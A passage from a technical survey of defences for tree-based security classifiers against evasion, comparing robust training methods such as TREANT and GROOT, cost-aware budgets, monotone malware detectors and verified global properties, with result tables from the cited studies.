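| Web spam | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.024 | 0.049 | approximate |
| RNA sequences | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.054 | exact |
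| Particle physics | 0.760 | 0.709 | 0.014 | 0.022 | approximate |

Fooling the robust models required larger changes to the input on all eleven datasets. The gains were greatest on images, where the required change was three to five times as large, with almost no loss of accuracy. The 2-or-6 result is especially informative because Chen and colleagues used the same data, number of trees and learning rate as in the adversarial boosting experiment, and this time robustness improved in L1, L2 and L∞.

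Results on the larger tables of features were weaker. On web spam, the only security dataset among the eleven, the average distance doubled, but the error rate also roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. The approximate distances are also probably too large. On the 2-or-6 task, the approximate attack needed an average change of 0.168 to fool the ordinary model, although the exact program found that 0.064 was enough.

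### Attackers who adapt to the whole tree

A tree-learning algorithm works from the top down and never revisits a split. Calzavara and colleagues argue that robust splitting therefore fails to account for later splits. Suppose the algorithm scores the first split on the assumption that an attacker gains nothing by sending a certain file to the left. Later splits on the left may create a benign leaf that the file can reach. The attacker sees the finished tree and will use that leaf, which the algorithm did not consider when it scored the first split. Calzavara and colleagues also object that Chen's four arrangements stop being representative once the attacker knows which ones the defender checks.

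Their method, TREANT, addresses both problems. At each step it minimises the loss under attack, which is

L^A(h, D) = maximum over D′ in A(D) of L(h, D′),

where h is the tree, L is its total error, and A(D) contains every version of the training data that the attacker could produce. Its robust splitting takes account of all the attacker's options at a node instead of four. A second component, attack invariance, passes constraints down the tree as it grows. These rule out later splits that would give the attacker a better option than the one the algorithm has already counted.

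TREANT also replaces the box with rules. Each rule names a feature, the range of values at which the rule applies, how much the attacker may add, and what the change costs. The attacker may apply rules in any order until a total budget runs out. A rule for the PDF gateway might let an attacker add 1 to 50 embedded objects, at a cost of 1, to a file that has no more than 500. With a budget of 3, the attacker could add up to 150 objects to a small file but could not remove any.

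Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of such trees on three public datasets. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Against the strongest attacker, TREANT beat the earlier methods by about 10% to 20%. Models trained with Chen's method were easy to evade, and more fragile than those trained with adversarial boosting. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' findings, but the two papers tested different datasets and kinds of attacker.

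TREANT is slow to train because it works out every possible attack in advance and then runs a numerical solver to score each split. The number of attacks can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

### A formula for the worst case

GROOT, which Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduced, avoids both the search and the solver. It computes worst-case Gini impurity from a formula. Suppose only malicious points move. Let B_L and B_R be the numbers of benign points on the left and right of a threshold, M_L and M_R the numbers of malicious points that must stay on each side, and I the number that can reach either. The attacker does most damage by putting

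x = (B_L · (M_R + I) − M_L · B_R) / (B_L + B_R)

of those I points on the left, after rounding x to a whole number and limiting it to the range from 0 to I. At this value, the left side holds the same share of the malicious points as of the benign ones, so the split reveals nothing.

In the example, a threshold of 0.50 has all four benign files on its left. Two malicious files must stay on the right, and the other two can cross. The formula gives x = (4 × 4 − 0)/4 = 4, so the attacker would do best with all four malicious files on the left. Only two can get there, which makes the worst case the 0.333 in the table. A similar formula applies when benign points can also move. Each threshold takes constant time to score, and training time grows in proportion to n log n for n training points, as it does for ordinary trees. Vos and Verwer put the growth at n² for both earlier robust methods.

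GROOT also considers more thresholds. Chen's algorithm tests only the midpoints between neighbouring values, which in the example include 0.375 and 0.50. GROOT adds the values at which a point comes within reach of the threshold, such as 0.45 (0.55 − 0.1) and 0.48 (0.58 − 0.1). Any threshold from 0.45 to just below 0.48 separates the eight files perfectly without an attack and lets only one malicious file cross under attack. Its worst-case impurity is 0.2, the same as at 0.40, but a threshold of 0.40 misclassifies the benign file at 0.45 even without an attack.

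Another setting, ρ, is the share of movable points that the algorithm allows to move. Vos and Verwer reason that only some malware writers will alter their code to evade a given detector. With ρ = 1, every malicious file within reach may cross the threshold, and with ρ = 0, training is ordinary. At ρ = 0.5, only one of the two files near 0.50 may cross, so the worst-case impurity of that threshold falls from 0.333 to 0.2, the same as for the threshold at 0.40. If a smaller share of attackers try to evade the gateway, 0.50 becomes the better threshold. However, attackers may copy one another once an evasion works, so the share observed in the past may be a poor guide to future attacks.

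Vos and Verwer compared single trees of up to four levels on fourteen datasets, with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and ρ = 1. They measured robust accuracy exactly, which is easy for single trees.

| Data | Ordinary tree | Chen's method | TREANT | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 0.340 | 0.843 | 0.837 | 0.874 |
| Breast cancer | 0.341 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Sonar | 0.049 | 0.336 | 0.500 | 0.432 |
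| Wine quality | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 0.681 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Training against even an approximate worst case brings most of the gain, and a more exact method adds little. Chen's shortcut closes about nine-tenths of the average gap between ordinary trees and GROOT. It therefore looks much better than it did in the TREANT experiments, at least for this kind of attacker. GROOT was on average about a hundred times faster than TREANT.

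### How far greedy methods fall short

All these methods are greedy, meaning that they choose the best available split at each node without looking ahead. This can fail badly if, for example, a file is malicious when exactly one of two features is high. No single split on either feature separates the classes at all, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing the first split, even though a two-level tree would separate them. Neither GROOT nor TREANT found a good split on data of this kind.

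Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, searched for the best whole tree instead. Normally this would mean solving one problem inside another, since the attacker responds to each tree the learner might build. They proved that for a single tree the two problems reduce to one. An attacker can make the tree misclassify a point exactly when they can move it into a leaf with the wrong label, so the learner only has to minimise the number of training points that can be moved into such a leaf.

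They give this task to general-purpose solvers, which choose a feature and threshold for every node and a label for every leaf. For each training point, the solver works out whether the point can go left, right or both ways at each node, follows every open path, and counts an error if any path ends at the wrong label. In the example, a tree with a single split at 0.50 has two errors, because the files at 0.55 and 0.58 can both reach the benign leaf. A split at 0.40 has one error, the benign file at 0.45.

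No classifier could avoid that last error by using this feature alone. The malicious file at 0.55 can move to 0.45, where a benign file already sits, and a classifier must give both the same answer. Vos and Verwer use this fact to calculate an upper limit on robust accuracy. They pair malicious and benign points whose possible positions overlap, using each point at most once. Any model makes at least one error on each pair, so the largest possible number of pairs is the smallest possible number of errors.

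Earlier comparisons, including Vos and Verwer's own, had used arbitrary budgets. The ceiling showed that this was a flaw, because the same budget can affect datasets very differently. A budget of 0.1 had no effect on the ceiling for one printing-industry dataset, but on a dataset of blood donors it meant that no model could do better than always guessing the more common class. Vos and Verwer therefore chose three budgets for each of eight datasets, spaced so that the task was neither trivial nor hopeless.

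Given 30 minutes per tree, the best variant, which starts from a GROOT tree and improves it, reached an average robust accuracy of 0.735. TREANT did worse than expected, partly because it often ran out of time and was then scored as a model that always gives the same answer. More surprisingly, the solvers found little room to improve on GROOT. Its robust accuracy on the training data was mostly within 5% of the best possible, and at worst about 87% of the best possible.

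These comparisons cover only small trees. The solvers could prove trees optimal only up to two levels deep on most datasets and four on some. The researchers recommend the method for data with up to a few thousand samples and tens of features. Malware benchmarks such as *EMBER2024* are far larger.

### Time and robustness in 2025

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares the methods under equal conditions on six datasets of at most 10,000 samples each. The researchers tuned every model for both ordinary and robust accuracy and allowed up to 48 hours per method and dataset. To set the L∞ budget for each dataset, they trained an ordinary random forest and searched for the budget at which an attacker could fool it on about a tenth of the inputs it normally got right, rather than choosing one by intuition.

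The table shows robust accuracy on three of the datasets and training time on two. Robust Boost, a method from 2019, accounts for the attacker in the loss that boosting minimises.

| Method | Malware | Payment fraud | Radar (ionosphere) | Seconds to train: fraud | Seconds to train: radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
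| Forest with Chen's splits | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| GROOT forest | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| TREANT forest | did not finish | did not finish | 0.88 | did not finish | 2,905 |
| Robust Boost | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 2,823 | 36 |
| Boosted trees with Chen's splits | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Forests built with GROOT or with Chen's splits offer the best balance of robustness and training time. They come close to the most robust model on each dataset and train in seconds. Robust Boost is slightly more robust on the malware and fraud data, but it takes about a thousand times as long as GROOT to train on the fraud data. TREANT did not finish training on any of the three larger datasets.

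Chen's boosted trees, the main result of the 2019 paper, did better than ordinary boosted trees on the fraud data but almost no better on malware or radar, and the researchers were unsure why. The budgets or the tuning may explain this, since the 2019 comparison used larger budgets and measured average distance instead of robust accuracy.

The fraud budget was supposed to fool an ordinary forest on about a tenth of inputs, yet the tuned forest in the final comparison failed on most of them. On malware, no method exceeded an ordinary accuracy of 0.60, so none of these models would make a useful detector. The researchers also warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the more common class. Robust Boost's ordinary and robust accuracies were equal on malware and also on fraud, as they would be for a model that always gave the same answer. These accuracies can't rule out that problem,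 and the false positive rate, which a security team would need, is missing.

Robust training was hardly necessary on the wine, credit and census datasets, where an ordinary forest tuned for robustness was about as robust as the specialised ones. Tuning this way requires verifying each candidate model as well as training it. For the GROOT forests and those with Chen's splits, verification took 10 to 100 times as long as training, so a faster training algorithm does little to shorten the process.

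### Choosing among many good trees

Another route is to train many accurate trees without any attacker in mind and look for robust ones among them. For most datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and researchers call this group the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first method that lists all such trees for real datasets, provided the trees are small. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of up to four levels. TreeFARMS skips large groups of these trees by proving that they can't contain a good one.

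*The Rashomon Set Has It All*, published in 2025, searched these sets for trees that were robust, fair, stable or private. Across seven measures, the sets almost always contained a tree that matched or beat one from a method designed for the property being measured. If this holds for security data, a team could compute the set once and choose from it, instead of running a different training algorithm for each goal.

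Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, have less confidence in any single tree. They proved that short lists of if-then rules are fragile when the data contain many examples of both classes. If the first rule tests one yes-or-no feature and answers "benign", an attacker can make any malicious file match it by flipping that feature. They propose keeping many near-optimal trees and either switching to another when attackers defeat the current one or rotating among several from the start.

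Switching helps only if the trees make different decisions. Let f be the tree under attack, g its replacement, and D′ the inputs that the attacker has altered to defeat f. Then

|error of g on D′ − error of f on D′| ≤ share of D′ on which f and g disagree.

If the two trees disagree on 5% of the altered inputs, switching between them can lower the error rate by at most five percentage points. In experiments with small trees, Hsu and colleagues built attacks against the most accurate tree and tried them on the others. The trees whose predictions on unaltered data differed most from the most accurate tree's withstood the attacks best.

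An attacker who knows about the reserve trees can aim at several at once. Hsu and colleagues answer that such attacks take a lot of computation and may not exist for sufficiently different trees, but they don't claim that diversity stops every adaptive attacker. Diversity can also expose training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and had a program try to reconstruct those records from up to 200 of the trees. Its reconstructions were more accurate when the trees differed more from one another. A vendor that trains on customers' files would therefore have reason to keep its reserve trees secret.

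The approach is also limited to small models. *Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees* notes that computing sets of near-optimal trees still takes immense memory, even when the trees are sparse. Security products use ensembles with thousands of splits, and nobody can list all the near-optimal ensembles of that size.

### The shape of the budget

The main objection to robust training is that the attacker's budget is usually a uniform box, which lets every feature rise or fall by the same amount, and no real attacker obeys such a limit. In PDFs, for example, adding objects is much easier than removing them. Training against the box therefore gives up accuracy to block removals that the attacker can't make, and offers no guarantee against large additions.

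Enlarging the box to cover every realistic change would extend the guarantee to real attackers, but it would also make more benign and malicious points overlap, and Vos and Verwer's ceiling falls with each new overlapping pair. If attackers can change some features almost without limit, a uniform box that covers those changes leaves nothing for any classifier to learn.

Most of the methods don't require a uniform box. Chen and colleagues allow a separate ε for each feature, and TREANT uses rules. GROOT lets the user fix a feature, limit it differently in each direction, or allow only malicious points to move. Vos and Verwer show in two-feature illustrations that these choices produce very different trees. But their comparison on fourteen datasets used the same box of 0.1 throughout, and their 2022 experiments also used only L∞ budgets. They acknowledge that the standard datasets were not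 meant for research on attacks, and list fraud and intrusion detection as future work.

Choosing the size of the box by algorithm doesn't solve the problem. The 2025 efficiency study arrived at a budget of 0.06 for credit data and 0.00015 for payment fraud, about 400 times smaller. These budgets measure how easily an ordinary forest breaks on each dataset. They don't measure what borrowers or fraudsters can change.

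The choice of box can even determine whether trees are vulnerable without robust training. Zaro tested ordinary forests and boosted trees on network attacks, using a box that allowed changes only to features that attackers control. Even at the larger budget of 0.5, both models detected more than 99% of the attack traffic altered by a search designed for trees. This was better than expected, so Zaro checked the models with the exact evasion program, which confirmed that they were robust within that box.

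## The case for rules drawn from what attackers can afford

Supporters of cost-based defences replace the uniform box with limits based on what it costs an attacker to raise or lower each feature. The classifier then gives up accuracy only to block changes that attackers can afford. Attackers can still evade it, but doing so may cost them more than the attack earns.

Attackers often find it much harder to change a feature in one direction than in the other. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* that anyone can remove Microsoft's digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to add one.

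### Trees trained on a list of costs

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) turns such judgements into a training method. An expert rates the cost of raising each feature's value as negligible, low, medium or high, and separately rates the cost of lowering it. The expert considers how much money an attacker would have to spend, whether the change would break the attack, and whether it would attract attention. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers, for example, needs a particular hash function, so removing it stops the mining.

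The researchers applied the method to spam links on Twitter. Spammers often send each click through a chain of redirects before it reaches the harmful page, and most of the 25 features describe those chains. The table shows four features.

| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the chain covers on the map | high | negligible | spammers have little control over where their machines are |
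| Servers per harmful page | low | high | hosts that tolerate malicious content are expensive |
| Different domains in the chain | low | negligible | using fewer domains makes a campaign less flexible |
| Tweets sent by the account | negligible | medium | very active accounts look suspicious |

Each cost class has a width, and cheaper changes get larger widths. The attacker can move feature j anywhere in the range

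[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j],

where l_j is the width for lowering the feature and h_j the width for raising it. One model used widths of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 for negligible, low, medium and high costs, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker could therefore raise the number of domains by 0.12 but lower it by only 0.06, and could not shorten the distance at all.

The eight training files from the earlier example have benign values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45 and malicious values of 0.55, 0.58, 0.80 and 0.90. Suppose the feature counts embedded objects, and the attacker can raise it by 0.3 but lower it by only 0.02. No malicious file can get below 0.53, so a threshold of 0.50 classifies every file correctly even under attack. A learner that assumed a uniform budget of 0.1 and moved the threshold to 0.40 would misclassify the benign file at 0.45 to block a change that the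 attacker can't make.

The learner still has to estimate the worst case for every candidate split. Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked four arrangements of the points that could cross the threshold. The cost-aware algorithm instead takes these points one at a time, scores the split with the point on each side, and leaves the point on the side where the split scores worse.

With the uniform budget and a threshold of 0.50, the uncertain malicious files are those at 0.55 and 0.58. Placing the first on the left gives a weighted impurity of 0.229, compared with 0 on the right, so the method places it on the left. Placing the second on the left then gives 0.333, compared with 0.2 on the right, so it goes on the left too. Here, 0.333 is the true worst case, but the method can miss the worst arrangement in other cases because it never moves a point once it has placed it. In tests on four datasets,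 it found a more damaging arrangement than the four-arrangement method for 88% to almost 100% of splits, and a less damaging one for at most 9%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues first tested this algorithm with a uniform L∞ budget instead of a cost list. The table gives the average smallest change that fooled each model, which they measured with the exact evasion program.

| Data | Boosted: ordinary | Boosted: four arrangements | Boosted: one at a time | Forest: ordinary | Forest: four arrangements | Forest: one at a time |
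|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.387 |
| RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Misfiring (ijcnn1) | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.111 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.061 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.041 | 0.190 | 0.266 |

On average, the change needed to fool the new boosted trees was 2.78 times as large as for ordinary trees and 1.25 times as large as for trees trained with four arrangements. For random forests, the paper reports ratios of 3.52 and 1.7, although its four results for the second comparison average only about 1.5. Much of the gain over ordinary training comes from the digit data, and none of the datasets concerns security. The gains also came with worse predictions on some datasets. On RNA sequences, the boosted model's false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 7.4%, and on the misfiring data, the new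 forest rarely predicted the less common class.

The researchers used the Twitter data, with 422,672 tweets, to test the cost list itself. They trained boosted trees with 19 sets of widths, in four families, and adapted the exact evasion program to minimise the attacker's total cost. For the family in the table below, a unit of change costs 1 for a negligible-cost feature, 2 for a low-cost one and 4 for a medium-cost one. The attacker can't change high-cost features at all.

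| Training | Widths: negligible, low, medium, high | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Uniform box | 0.03 for all | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Uniform box | 0.05 for all | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| Uniform box | 0.10 for all | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware | 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
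| Cost-aware | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 97.0% | 4.1% | 0.064 |
| Cost-aware | 0.28, 0.14, 0.07, 0 | 94.4% | 4.3% | 0.043 |
| Cost-aware | 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

The best cost-aware model made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training did. Two of the models trained with uniform boxes raised the cost further, but flagged 7.3% and 12% of harmless links. The cost list therefore improves the trade-off between robustness and false positives rather than maximising robustness. The cost-aware model with the smallest widths was more expensive to evade than the model with the smallest uniform box, and had less than half its false positives. Part of this advantage may come from the new algorithm, because the researchers trained the uniform models with the four-arrangement method.

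The simulated attacker also used the defender's cost list, so the 10.6-fold gain depends on that list being right. The model still held up reasonably well against attackers who ignored the list. Fooling it took about six times as much change, measured by L1 or L2 distance, as fooling the ordinary model.

Widening the budget did not always increase robustness. In the table, the attack cost rose slightly and then fell by two-thirds as the widths grew. It fell throughout in another family of widths, rose in a third, and varied irregularly in the last. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that defenders must tune the widths, but they don't isolate a cause.

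The eight files illustrate one possible cause. If attackers can lower the feature by 0.5, they can arrange the malicious files so that both sides of any threshold hold equal numbers of benign and malicious files. Every split then has a worst-case impurity of 0.5, the same as no split at all, so splitting on the feature gives no gain in training. But a threshold of 0.50 would still have forced an attacker to lower the feature value of the file at 0.90 by 0.4. Training against changes so large that no split can withstand them may therefore discard splits that would have made evasion harder.

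### Classifiers that padding cannot fool

If attackers can easily raise a feature but can hardly ever lower it, the defender doesn't need to choose widths. A monotone classifier f satisfies a simpler rule:

if x_j ≤ x′_j for every feature j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Suppose the gateway blocks a PDF and the attacker can only add material to it. Adding material lowers no feature value, so the score is at least as high as before and the gateway blocks the new file too. This holds for any blocked file and any amount of padding, even if the attacker knows the whole model. Proving it requires no solver, unlike verifying an ordinary ensemble.

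The gateway's small tree breaks the rule, because adding pages to a PDF that contains JavaScript can lower its score from 0.90 to 0.30. XGBoost, which Incer and colleagues used, can prevent this. It rejects any split on a constrained feature that would give the side with higher values a lower score.

Later splits could undo a constraint that is checked only one split at a time. Suppose a split on the number of JavaScript keywords gives a score of 0.1 on the low side and 0.7 on the high side. Further splits might create a leaf of 0.8 on the low side and one of 0.2 on the high side, and adding a keyword could then take a file from 0.8 to 0.2. XGBoost therefore sets a bound between the two scores, such as 0.4, and passes it down the tree. Later leaves on the low side can't exceed 0.4, and those on the high side can't fall below it. This makes each tree monotone, and a sum of monotone trees is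 also monotone.

Most of the work is choosing features whose values attackers can't lower with little effort. Incer and colleagues reviewed 13 categories of features from an earlier detector for Windows programs and kept eight, some only in part. A malware author can easily import a library without using it, but removing one that the malware needs takes more effort. But an attacker could avoid listing a library in the file by loading it while the program runs, so the researchers combined both kinds of import into one feature.

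The researchers made similar changes to other features. Attackers can easily swap one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) for another, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer. Each signature feature is 1 when a particular trusted company's signature is missing, so removing a signature can only raise the score. They dropped the network addresses a program contacts because attackers can easily change them. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

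The data covered 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained the classifiers on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The two classifiers differed in both their features and the monotonicity constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

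The guarantee also applies only to malware that the classifier already detects, and the share it detects shrinks as malware changes. The monotone model trained in March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first but only 44% in June 2014, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary model's detection rate also fell, from 68% to 47%.

The researchers recovered some of the lost detections by combining the two classifiers and blocking a program if either one flagged it. Each needed a stricter threshold, because a false alarm from either would count. With these thresholds, on one test date, the monotone classifier detected 56% of malware and the ordinary one detected 69%. Together they detected 73% at a false positive rate of about 1%, nearly matching the 74% that an ordinary classifier detected when used alone. The easy changes in the threat model could not reduce detection below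 56%, but they might still hide the 17% of malware that only the ordinary classifier caught.

Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in late 2018, when it added monotone models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus. The first were logistic regressions, not trees. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, so it is monotone if none of the weights is negative. Microsoft runs these models alongside ordinary ones and combines their outputs with another model. A learned combination doesn't automatically keep the guarantee of the either-or rule, because padding can still lower the ordinary models' scores.

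According to Microsoft, the monotone models detect less malware overall but catch some files that would otherwise get through because of benign-looking features. One example is LockerGoga, ransomware whose makers signed it with trusted certificates. By the following year, Microsoft was using three monotone models, one of which protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. This suggests the models are useful in practice, but Microsoft did not publish their false positive rates or say how many of the blocked files contained deliberate padding.

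Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one if the defender processes the features suitably. One way is to use the robust classifier's own output as a new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, so a classifier that copies this feature is both monotone and robust. In principle, then, a monotone design need not be less accurate than any other robust design, though the proof doesn't provide a way to find the right features.

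### A smaller price for monotonicity

In *More Is Never Less* (November 2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro traced part of the lost accuracy to how detectors represent files. They studied Android apps, which a program can describe as a set of strings, such as permissions and function calls. Detectors usually have a fixed vocabulary of strings taken from the training data, and record which of these each app contains. In their data, 85% of the distinct strings in later apps had not appeared in the training year, so such a detector could not use them.

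A small vocabulary is a particular problem for monotone detectors. If a benign app contains every visible feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% if the detector can read every string.

Their detector, MalSets, uses multiple-instance learning, which treats each app as a bag of separate items and looks for signs of malice in any of them. It scores an app S as follows:

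1. A text model turns each string s into a list of numbers, e(s). This also works for strings that were not in the training data.
2. A small neural network, φ, turns that list into 200 values, called channels.
3. For each channel j, the detector keeps only the largest value in the app: r_j(S) = max over s in S of φ_j(e(s)).
4. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima plus a constant, with no negative weights.

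Suppose a detector has two channels with weights of 1 and 0.5. An app has one string, with channel values of 0.9 and 0.2, so its score is 1.0. An attacker then adds a harmless string with values of 0.1 and 0.6. The maximum values in the two channels are now 0.9 and 0.6, and the score rises to 1.2. If the detector averaged the values in each channel instead, the averages would be 0.5 and 0.4, and the score would drop to 0.7.

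The weight constraint applies only to the final step, so the neural network can still learn complicated patterns within each string. Without the constraint, an added string could raise a channel that counts in the app's favour. A white-box attack evaded the unconstrained version in about 96% of cases.

The researchers used 224,965 apps from Google's app store, dated 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year, then updated it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

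| Type of detector | F1: unconstrained | F1: monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network, fixed vocabulary | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

Five attacks inserted as many as 100 code fragments from benign apps into each malicious app, and none evaded any of the monotone detectors. A white-box attack evaded the unconstrained boosted trees every time. Without an attack, MalSets scored about the same as the unconstrained boosted trees, but the best unconstrained competitor scored higher, at 43.6. Expanding the vocabulary of the monotone boosted trees to 100,000 strings raised their score only to 28.2, so most of MalSets's advantage over them comes from other parts of its design.

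These results come from one dataset, and the attacks used precomputed effects on features instead of rebuilding every app. Android data also suit the method unusually well, because each app's description is entirely a set of strings. Descriptions of Windows programs also include byte counts and header values, which need separate treatment.

### Properties that hold for every input

Monotonicity expresses only one kind of knowledge about attackers. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to satisfy several properties at once. The properties are global, meaning they hold for every possible input, not only those in a test set.

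| Property | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The score never falls, or never rises, as a chosen feature increases. |
| Stability | Changing one cheap feature to any value moves the score by at most c. |
| High confidence | If the classifier is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing one cheap feature can't make the verdict benign. |
| Redundancy | To overturn such a confident verdict, an attacker must change cheap features in more than one group. |
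| Small neighbourhood | If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c · ε. |

For a detector of Twitter spam accounts, the researchers based some of the rules on market prices. They examined 6,125 underground forum posts offering accounts for sale. On average, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598, and those with longer names cost $298. The researchers required that the malice score never fall as the name gets longer, so a spammer who wants to lower the score by changing the name's length has to buy a more expensive account. Accounts with more followers also cost more, so the score may never rise as the number of followers increases.

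The classifier is a list of rules. Each rule adds a number to the score if all its conditions hold. A total score of zero or more means malicious. Any tree ensemble can take this form, with one rule for each leaf. Training alternates between adding a tree to improve accuracy and restoring any properties that the new tree breaks.

A detector for cryptojacking, the secret mining of cryptocurrency by websites, illustrates a repair. The detector uses two features: whether the site uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and how many background threads (web workers) it runs. More workers should never lower the score.

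1. An integer program searches for two inputs that break the property. It finds two sites that both use WebAssembly, one with one worker and the other with three. The site with three workers has the lower score.
2. Let R₁ be the total from the rules that apply to the site with one worker, and R₂ the total for the site with three. The training program adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, which also covers every other pair of sites that triggers the same rules.
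3. The program replaces the sharp thresholds with smooth curves so that it can retrain by gradient descent. It adjusts the rules to improve accuracy while obeying the constraint.
4. It restores the sharp thresholds and searches again. This time the search proves that no pair breaks the property, so the repair is complete.

With larger models, the loop may repeat many times, keeping every earlier constraint. If the constraints conflict, it stops without producing a classifier, although this did not happen in the experiments.

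Ordinary XGBoost detected 87.0% of the spam accounts at a false positive rate of 2.3%. Enforcing all five properties reduced detection to 81.6% and raised the false positive rate to 2.4%. With four properties enforced, the cryptojacking detector still caught every malicious site, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Ordinary models took about a minute to train, but the median time for models with verified properties was 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links.

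For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in constraint worked better than the general method, detecting 86.7% of the spam accounts rather than 83.2%, with fewer false positives. On spam links, monotone XGBoost detected 99.4% at a false positive rate of 1.7%, compared with 99.0% at 1.5% for the ordinary version. Monotonicity can therefore reduce performance by far less than the 13 points that Incer and colleagues measured, at least when only seven of 25 features need the constraint.

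The strength of the other guarantees depends on their constants. If the standard logistic function converts scores to probabilities, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9. For spam accounts, the stability property allowed a change in one cheap feature to move the score by 8, and the small-neighbourhood property allowed a move of 5. Either move is large enough to turn a "malicious" verdict at 98% confidence into a benign one. The high-confidence and redundancy properties rule out some of these reversals, but not when a spammer changes the profile, links and mentions at the same time.

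### When the prices are wrong

All these defences depend on someone's judgement of what attackers can afford, and experts can disagree. The two Twitter studies used the same data on spam links and shared three authors. In 2019, Chen, Wang and colleagues rated most features of the redirect chains as cheap to change in either direction. In 2021, Chen, Liao and colleagues rated them all as expensive, because a single attacker can't easily control the chains. They also treated the number of tweets as trivial to change, although the earlier study had rated increasing it as medium cost.

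If a box is slightly too narrow, attackers can go a little beyond the range the defender prepared for. A mistake about which way attackers can move a feature does more damage to a monotone classifier, because the guarantee doesn't limit how far the score can drop when a feature falls. Incer and colleagues would have made this mistake if they had not noticed that attackers could swap one kind of import for another.

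How hard it is to manipulate a feature also changes as attackers find new methods. Microsoft reports that malware makers impersonate registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, so a valid certificate is weaker evidence than it may seem. Incer and colleagues trusted only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. An attacker who stole one of those companies' signing keys could still get around the rule.

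Even an accurate estimate of how hard each feature is to change doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to remove malicious features. Incer and colleagues call removal "not trivial" rather than impossible, since a malware author may find another way to do the same job. Some features are much safer to rely on than others. Ransomware has to read and write many files, but a program may be able to do without a particular library. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or disguise features in Android apps, but leave such attacks out of their tests.

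Monotone classifiers also have to ignore any sign of innocence that an attacker could cheaply fake. If malicious and harmless programs differ only in such signs, the classifier can't tell them apart. It can still use some signs that are expensive to fake, such as the trusted signatures. Cheap signs can be valuable too, and the high-confidence property lets a classifier use some of them. A classifier with that property detected 97.6% of spam links, compared with 79.9% for one that used only features that are expensive to fake. But the high-confidence classifier had a false positive rate of 5.4%, more than three times that of the ordinary model.

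## The case for alerting on unusual inputs

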